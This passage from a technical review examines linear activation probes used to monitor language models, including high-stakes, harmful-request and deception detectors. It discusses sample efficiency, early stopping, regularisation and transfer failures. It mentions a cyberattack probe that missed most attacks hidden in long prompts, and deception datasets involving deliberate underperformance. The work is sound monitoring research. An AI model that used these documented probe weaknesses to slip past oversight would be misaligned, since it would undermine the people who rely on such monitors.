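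Checkervarty proposes a way to estimate R before training a full set of probes. The developer lists K kinds of conversation, generates examples of each, trains a probe on one kind and measures its AUROC on the others. If that AUROC is T, the estimate is

R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

The estimate is 1 when transfer is perfect and K when it is at chance. For instruction-following, which has six kinds and a T of 0.80, the estimate is 3.0, but the measured median over the test sets is 6.3. The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured R on 8 of 13 test sets with synthetic data and 12 of 14 with real data.

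Always guessing 2.5 would have come within a factor of two on 7 of the 13 and 11 of the 14. That constant was chosen with hindsight, but the comparison shows that the rule adds little for individual test sets. The rule does put the three concepts in the right order.

Checkervarty recommends the measurement for developers who have seen no real traffic, because it scores the probe only on generated conversations. In the experiment, however, the real development conversations determined when to stop training those probes. A developer without them would have to choose the stopping point differently, and the published values of T might not apply.

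Checkervarty also tested 118 other predictors of the half-gain size, such as measures of how well the two classes separate in the activations. With only 14 test sets, some of these would correlate well by chance. The best had a rank correlation of 0.60, but a permutation test that accounted for the search across all 118 gave a p-value of 0.44.

### Breadth and depth in other studies

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found that probes that distinguish true from false answers benefited more from a wider variety of training tasks than from more examples per dataset. They trained on up to 41 datasets covering 14 types of task and tested on three other types. Accuracy generally rose as they added training tasks. Increasing the training data from 10 to 800 examples per dataset made little difference, which suggests that the variety of the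 added tasks helped, not just the extra examples.

Ten examples from each of 41 datasets add up to 410 training examples. Liu and colleagues also used 100 validation examples per dataset, or 4,100 in all, to choose the probe's inputs. They trained a preliminary probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7B, selected the one or two heads whose probes did best on each dataset's validation examples, and joined the outputs of the selected heads. If they kept this selection for the smallest training sets, it used ten times as many labels as the training.

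They suggest that so few examples were enough because the probes are linear. But each head produces 128 numbers, so 41 different heads would give the final probe 5,248 inputs for 410 examples, and even a linear probe could easily overfit. Selecting the heads may have helped more, since that step used labels from all 41 datasets to discard most of the model's activations.

Kirch and colleagues (2026) also found that the value of a data source depends on the concept being probed. Their paper, *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, studies training data that the monitored model did not write. Checkervarty reports that they concluded that how the data is generated matters most when a behaviour is defined by the intent of a reply rather than its surface form. Instruction-following is arguably such a behaviour.

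In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One probe, trained only on short conversations, missed 87.9 per cent of attacks hidden in very long prompts, a kind of input its training data did not cover. A probe of the same form missed 1.3 per cent when the training data included long prompts, but training on them cost 22 times as much.

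Checkervarty found that varying the model that wrote the synthetic data helped where varying the kind of conversation did not. Combining general-prompt sets from the four writing models raised the AUROC of high-stakes probes from 0.884 to 0.933, but made almost no difference for instruction-following. The combined sets were also larger, but size alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because the high-stakes curves for the separate sets were rising only slowly by 590 samples.

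### Early stopping on data like the test data

Checkervarty trained probes on synthetic conversations but used labelled real conversations to choose which of up to 200 training passes to keep. These development conversations came from the same sources as the test sets, but none appeared in both. An "80-sample" high-stakes probe therefore depended on 1,988 labelled conversations, and the totals for the harmful and instruction-following probes were 370 and 484.

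Early stopping only chooses among the directions the probe passes through while training on the synthetic data. But stopping earlier acts much like a stronger ridge penalty, so choosing the stopping point on real conversations amounts to tuning the penalty for the test data. This is likely to help most with small training sets, where the risk of overfitting is greatest. If so, each learning curve is too high at small sample sizes, and the probes appear to need fewer samples than they would without the real labels.

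Checkervarty's experiment with real training data allows a partial check because it reverses the roles of the two sources, training the probe on real conversations and using synthetic ones to decide when to stop. The table compares the two arrangements for high-stakes probes.

| Training data / data for early stopping | 10 samples | 30 | 80 | 170 | 350 | 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic / real | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
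| Real / synthetic | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Real conversations are better training data when there are many of them, but with 80 samples or fewer, probes trained on synthetic conversations score higher. Early stopping on real data could explain this advantage. In the reversed arrangement, cutting the samples from 590 to 80 lowers the score by 0.058, more than three times the average drop of 0.016 in the original arrangement.

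A difference in the mix of conversations could also produce this pattern. Chatbot conversations make up more than half of the real high-stakes development set, while the synthetic sets contain equal numbers of each kind. A random draw of ten examples will miss a kind that makes up 15 per cent of the set about one time in five. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from early stopping.

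Both arrangements use real conversations from the test sources, either for training or for early stopping. A direct test would set aside part of the synthetic data for early stopping, for example 16 of the 80 conversations, and use real conversations only for the final score. Without such a test, the ranking of concepts by how much data they need is better supported than any particular number of samples, because instruction-following needed the most data in both arrangements.

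In the reversed experiment, a harmful-reply probe trained on 80 of the 290 real development conversations had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.91 for the best probe trained on any of the synthetic sets. A developer who has a few hundred labelled conversations from the right source should therefore train on at least some of them. A developer without any such conversations cannot follow the procedure behind the 80-sample figure.

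McKenzie and colleagues did train on such conversations. Their development sets are the same 1,908 conversations that Checkervarty later used for early stopping. After training probes on synthetic data, they trained them for 20 more passes on a small number of real samples, half of them high-stakes. As few as 32 real samples improved the probes. With enough real samples, the probes did better than the strongest language model they had prompted to do the same task. The synthetic data still helped when there were 256 real samples, since probes trained only on the real samples did worse.

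McKenzie and colleagues trained probes only on synthetic data, and these had an AUROC above 0.99 on new synthetic conversations and about 0.92 on six real test sets. Checkervarty's high-stakes probes did about as well with far fewer samples, but they were tested on only four of those six sets, and Checkervarty used a different probed model and a prompt that described the test conversations. Because of these differences, the results do not show that most of McKenzie and colleagues' 8,000 training conversations were unnecessary.

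### Choosing probes on data unlike the test data

Kramár and colleagues deliberately made their validation data different from their test data. For example, the harmless everyday prompts in the validation set were unrelated to programming, while those in the test set were all about it. They trained each probe for 1,000 passes through the training set and saw at most mild overfitting on the validation data.

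They also trained 100 copies of each probe from different random starting weights and kept the one with the lowest validation loss, a weighted error rate. Its test loss was lower than that of the copy with median validation loss, by 0.008 on average and 0.003 in the median case. Switching from the simplest linear probe to the best design lowered test loss by 0.039.

Kramár and colleagues often selected a copy that did much worse on the test data than the best of the 100. They suggest that a better mix of validation data might help them select a copy closer to the best. The benefit of selection may therefore depend on how closely the validation data resemble the test data. Checkervarty's development data resembled the test data very closely, so selection may have helped more there than it would for a developer who cannot foresee what users will send.

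Even a probe with almost no training data can depend on such a choice. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a deception probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) that uses a single question, "Are you being deceptive?" The probe's direction is the difference between the model's activations for the answers "Yes" and "No", which is a difference of class means with one example per class. There are therefore no training steps to stop and no penalty to tune. But the researchers chose the probe's orientation from empirical results, and it is the opposite of what one would expect. They presumably needed labelled examples of deception to make that choice.

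## Whether simpler probes transfer better to new kinds of text

Limiting a probe's capacity can stop it from relying on a quirk of its training data, such as the layout of the prompts, but only if using the quirk takes more capacity than detecting the intended property. In three studies from 2026, simpler probes sometimes transferred better and sometimes worse.

### A probe that could identify the benchmark

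Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether a language model represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks. LogiQA 2.0 supplied deductive logic problems about a short passage, ARC-Challenge supplied science questions, which they labelled inductive, and αNLI supplied abductive questions, in which the model picks the better of two explanations. They ran the questions through Qwen3-14B and trained a ridge-penalized logistic probe on the vector at the last token of each prompt.

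At layer 32 of 40, the probe had a cross-validated accuracy of 100 per cent. A permutation test gave a p-value below 0.0002, about the smallest possible with 5,000 shuffles. But the examples of each kind of reasoning all came from a single benchmark, so a probe that only distinguished the benchmarks would get the same results. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with both format and reasoning, so the low p-value doesn't show which of the two the probe detected.

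The αNLI questions have two answer options and the others have four. When the researchers kept only LogiQA and ARC, accuracy was still nearly perfect, so the probe did not need the number of options. They report that a classifier given only the number of options was right 33.3 per cent of the time. That figure looks like an error, because labelling two-option questions abductive and all the others deductive would get two thirds right.

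For their main control, they used ridge regression to predict each vector from its benchmark, its number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted this prediction from the vector and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, which is chance level.

Accuracy falls by design, because subtracting each benchmark's contribution gives the three classes nearly the same average vector m. A linear probe's average score for a class is w · m + b, so the classes have nearly the same average score, and no linear probe can separate them. Accuracy would have fallen even if Qwen had represented the three kinds of reasoning separately. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the control may remove genuine signal, and suggest subtracting only the effects of option count and response length. Their experiment shows that 100 per cent accuracy is no evidence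 of separate reasoning modes, but it does not show that the model lacks them.

Their other evidence is also inconclusive. They compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three modes, and the closest description matched the intended mode 42.5 per cent of the time. They treat this as close to the 33.3 per cent expected by chance, but with 750 answers it is about five standard errors higher. Differences in vocabulary between the benchmarks could explain the excess. Steering the model along the direction between two modes did not change its answers significantly more than steering it along random directions, but the test used at most 15 questions.

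### Why a simpler probe would use the same cue

Suppose a representation has two coordinates,

h₁ = 3y + u₁ and h₂ = y + u₂

where y is 1 or −1, h₁ reflects the format, h₂ reflects the property of interest, and u₁ and u₂ are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear probe gives h₁ three times the weight of h₂ and labels 99.9 per cent of new examples from the same source correctly. In a second source, the format is unrelated to the property, so h₁ is 3s + u₁, where s is 1 or −1 at random. There the probe is right 50.2 per cent of the time. A probe on h₂ alone would be right 84.1 per cent of the time in both sources.

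A stronger ridge penalty does not help, because the three-to-one direction is also the difference of class means, so the penalty shortens the weight vector without changing its direction. A probe limited to one input does best on the training source by using h₁, but it then performs at chance on the second source. More examples from the training source only bring the weights closer to a three-to-one ratio.

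The same argument applies to the benchmark probe, whose training and test folds all contained the format cue, so the researcher has to change the data instead. Sahoo and colleagues recommend putting all three kinds of reasoning in the same format, or probing for different kinds of reasoning within a single benchmark.

### Medical answers in four writing styles

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, changed the writing style while keeping the facts the same. They took 500 American medical exam questions from the MedQA collection and paired each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles, or registers: textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note in shorthand, and casual internet language. The clinical-note version of one question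 reads "Most common etiology R-sided HF?"

Mishra and colleagues trained the probes to predict whether an answer was correct, using the textbook versions of 400 questions, and tested them on all four versions of the other 100. They used four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The logistic probe's average AUROC was 0.775 on textbook prose, 0.728 on patient questions, 0.696 on casual language and 0.631 on clinical notes. For each model and each version of the questions, they chose the layer with the best test score. When they chose the layer using only textbook data, as a developer without other data would have to, the average drop in AUROC from the textbook version to the others grew from 0.095 to 0.160.

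Only part of the drop in score on clinical notes is a failure to transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* points out that a probe's score can fall under a distribution shift because the new data carry less information about the target. A logistic probe trained on clinical notes reached only 0.684 on new notes, so training on the right kind of text recovered about a third of the drop.

The researchers also tried an MLP probe with 128 hidden units and a probe that uses the difference of class means. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four models. The two comparisons use layers chosen in different ways, and the text outside the textbook register includes rewritten versions of the training questions in both.

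| Register | Logistic / difference of means | Logistic / MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.776 / 0.754 | 0.780 / 0.807 |
| Patient | 0.737 / 0.723 | 0.755 / 0.766 |
| Casual | 0.699 / 0.690 | 0.723 / 0.738 |
| Clinical note | 0.673 / 0.731 | 0.704 / 0.743 |

On held-out questions only, the MLP scored 0.037 higher on average than the logistic probe. Its extra capacity evidently did not harm transfer, since its advantage was largest on the hardest register. But Mishra and colleagues used early stopping only for the MLP, so better regularisation could explain some of the advantage.

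The difference-of-means probe did slightly worse than logistic regression on three registers but better on clinical notes, where it led by an average of 0.070 on held-out questions. That lead is larger than the 0.053 the logistic probe gained from training on clinical notes, though the layers again differed.

### Was the ridge penalty too strong or too weak?

Mishra and colleagues suggest that the ridge penalty makes the logistic probe fit textbook prose too closely, and that the difference of means does better because it has no penalty. But a logistic probe's direction approaches the difference of means as the penalty grows, so if the penalty was the problem, it is at least as likely to have been too weak as too strong.

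They set C = 1 in scikit-learn, a Python library in which C is the inverse of the penalty strength. With 800 training examples, this equals λ = 1/800 when the loss is an average over examples. Gao and colleagues also used λ = 1/n for their lightly penalised probe, and tuning λ improved on it. The models' vectors have 2,304 to 4,096 dimensions, enough for a linear probe to fit any labels for 800 examples in general position. The probe's probabilities were also extreme. For Llama-3-8B, the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect answers was 0.64 on textbook prose, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on casual language. A strong penalty would have kept the probabilities closer to one half.

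*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives a formula for a closely related family of linear probes that shows how a weak penalty could hurt transfer. Take a direction along which examples of the same class vary, with variance e. The formula multiplies the part of the mean difference along that direction by

λ / (e + λ)

For e = 1, the factor is 0.999 at λ = 1,000 and 0.001 at λ = 0.001. It does not change any part along directions in which the training examples do not vary within their class. There are many such directions when there are more dimensions than examples, and a weakly penalised probe relies almost entirely on them. Clinical notes may well vary along directions in which 800 textbook examples do not.

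On separable data, logistic regression instead approaches the direction with the largest margin as the penalty vanishes, according to *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025). That direction depends only on the examples closest to the boundary.

Pairing the answers could also favour the difference of means. Each question appears once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one, so subtracting the class means cancels whatever the two prompts share. In logistic regression, the shared part cancels only if the probe fits both examples equally well. A stronger penalty makes the examples' influence more equal, so this explanation also implies that it should help.

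To tell whether the penalty was too strong or too weak, a researcher could keep the layer and the 800 training examples fixed, vary λ from far below 1/800 to far above it, and measure AUROC on held-out clinical notes. AUROC should rise as λ falls if the penalty was too strong, and rise with λ towards that of the difference of means if it was too weak. The researcher could then choose λ using only textbook data to test whether a developer could have found a better value without clinical notes.

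Two other studies found that high-dimensional probes did better with stronger penalties than C = 1, though neither result concerns a change of register. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that C = 0.001 worked best on all three of its datasets for detecting false answers. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) tried values of C from 0.05 to 4, and its probes improved steadily as the penalty became stronger.

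### Answer length as a possible cue

Claude tended to make correct answers longer than incorrect ones. A classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten answers, compared with 0.52 on MedQA's original answer options. When Mishra and colleagues trained and tested the probe on the original options, its average AUROC fell from 0.775 to 0.653. The probe may therefore have used length or another trait of Claude's writing for part of its score, although they conclude that length does not explain its success. Their shuffled-label test, which gave an average AUROC of 0.488, cannot rule this out, because shuffling also breaks the link between length and the label.

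This affects their largest reported loss. When they applied the textbook probe to two other sets of exam questions, AUROC fell by 0.12 on the medical part of MMLU and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, an Indian collection. They argue that the length difference does not affect their comparisons because Claude produced all the inputs in the same way, but Claude had not rewritten these two sets. The fairer baseline may therefore be the 0.653 from MedQA's original options. Against that baseline, the 0.65 on MMLU is no loss, and the 0.56 on MedMCQA is a loss of about 0.09. This comparison is rough because the 0.653 comes from a separately trained probe.

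Their follow-up tests fit this interpretation. AUROC stayed at 0.56 when Claude turned MedMCQA's questions into MedQA-style cases but left the answers unchanged, and rose to 0.73 when Claude rewrote the answers too.

The probe also learned something other than length. The researchers built 84 pairs of correct and incorrect claims for questions that people had posted online. The claims in each pair were almost equally long, and counting words gave an AUROC of 0.51. The probes still reached 0.695 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 on Llama-3-8B, but only 0.606 and 0.542 on the two smaller models.

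### Language learners' essays from nine collections

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to predict a writer's level in a foreign language, from A1 (beginner) to C (advanced). They used 6,049 essays in seven languages from nine corpora. They held out a random 20 per cent of all the essays in one test and one whole corpus at a time in the other.

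The probes were scored with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and counts an error of two levels four times as heavily as an error of one. The average kappa over all models, layers and probes was 0.587 on the random test set and 0.379 on held-out corpora (though the entries in the paper's table average only about 0.36). A baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length fell less, from 0.446 to 0.336.

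The researchers compared three linear methods with two MLPs. On held-out corpora, their averages ranged only from 0.34 for linear regression to 0.38 for the MLP classifier. But how these two compare depends on vector size. The table gives kappa averaged over layers.

| Probed model and vector size | Linear regression: random test / held-out corpus | MLP classifier: random test / held-out corpus |
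|---|---|---|
| Gemma 0.3B, 768 | 0.610 / 0.385 | 0.442 / 0.312 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 1,024 | 0.624 / 0.401 | 0.650 / 0.377 |
| E5-Large, 1,024 | 0.588 / 0.446 | 0.648 / 0.412 |
| Qwen3 4B, 2,560 | 0.630 / 0.323 | 0.674 / 0.396 |
| Qwen3 8B, 4,096 | 0.531 / 0.248 | 0.694 / 0.406 |
| E5-Mistral 7B, 4,096 | 0.459 / 0.285 | 0.582 / 0.332 |
| Llama 8B, 4,096 | 0.486 / 0.279 | 0.629 / 0.403 |

Linear regression transferred better than the MLP on all three models with at most 1,024 dimensions and worse on all four with more. On Qwen3 0.6B and E5-Large, it transferred better despite scoring lower on the random test set. Seven models are too few to establish a rule, and some of these gaps are small.

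Ordinary overfitting could explain the reversal. For unpenalised linear regression with n examples and d independent, normally distributed inputs, the expected extra squared error on new data is

noise variance × d / (n − d − 1)

The random split left about 4,839 essays for training. Without a penalty, the extra error is 0.27 times the noise variance with 1,024 dimensions and 5.5 times with 4,096. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan used a ridge penalty, but with the same fixed strength for every model. The linear probe on Qwen3 8B may therefore have overfitted more than the MLP, even though it has 4,097 parameters and the MLP has 16.8 million. Tuning the penalty for each model would test this.

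No choice of penalty stops a probe from using the identity of the corpus. If A1 counts as 1 and C as 5, the average level ranges from 2.5 for the Italian essays to 4.1 for a set of English ones. A probe that only recognised the corpus and gave its average level, rounded to a whole number, would have a kappa of about 0.23 on a test set with the same mix of essays. On a held-out corpus, any constant answer has a kappa of 0. The average fall in kappa in the experiment was about the same size as this difference, although this does not prove that the probes relied on corpus identity to that extent.

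Holding out a corpus often removes a whole language from training, since only English and Portuguese have more than one corpus. The corpora also differ in how their texts were assigned levels. In one Portuguese corpus, each text's label is the level of the student's course, while crowd workers ranked one English corpus by comparing pairs of essays. Some of the fall may therefore come from inconsistent labels, which no probe could overcome.

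### Which directions the probe keeps

Limiting a probe to a few directions improves transfer if they are the right ones. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) splits the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the training data vary. On three unfamiliar deception datasets, probes restricted to a small, suitable set of components did nearly as well as probes trained on those datasets.

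A developer without data from the new source has to find those components another way. Yoo and Skapars used a language model to score each component on whether it reflected deception in general, based on the examples that activated it most and least. Using the highest-scoring components closed 78 per cent of the gap between the ordinary probe and the best probe on a dataset about insider trading, but only 25 per cent on a dataset about deliberate underperformance.

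Choosing directions on the training data alone can make transfer worse, because features that predict well in training can fail on other data, like the single input in the worked example. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on eight datasets with shifted prompts, such as translations or altered names. Probes built on sparse-autoencoder features often did worse than logistic regression on the original activations.

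Simpler probes do help when there are too few examples to train a larger one. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compared linear and MLP probes for detecting false answers in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two. The MLPs rarely did much better, and in several conditions with little data they did far worse, probably because they overfitted the smaller class.

### Tests that can reveal a dataset cue

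Holding out whole datasets reveals cues that a random split hides, but one held-out dataset is not enough. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), the best kind of probe had an average AUROC of 0.918 on held-out datasets and 0.998 on data like its training data. The standard deviation of accuracy across held-out datasets was 0.25 to 0.30, and the choice of dataset mattered more than the type of probe. With a standard deviation of 0.25, an average over nine datasets has a standard error of about 0.08, so a small difference between two probes could easily be due to the choice of datasets.

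This test also requires each dataset to contain more than one label, or each label to come from more than one dataset. Sahoo and colleagues could not have used it, because holding out LogiQA would have left no deductive questions for training.

A researcher who has to compare separate sets of text can match them first. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) sets a strict standard for probes that look for signs that a model has trained on a benchmark's questions. If the model has not seen the benchmark, someone who reads only the questions should do no better than chance at telling which set each came from. Subtracting the effect of imperfect matching afterwards is less reliable. The p-value of one of Braun's results rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 after he allowed for the uncertainty in the correction.

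A classifier that reads only the prompt text shows how much a probe could achieve from wording alone. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used one as a baseline for probes that detect harmful requests. On a dataset whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the baseline's. On a second dataset it was 0.03 to 0.20 higher, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Testing on the first dataset alone would have understated how much the probes depended on wording.

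If a probe fails on a new dataset, training a new probe on that dataset shows whether the activations still contain the information. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) did this for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Linear probes trained separately on each dataset worked, so the information was present but its relation to the activations had changed.
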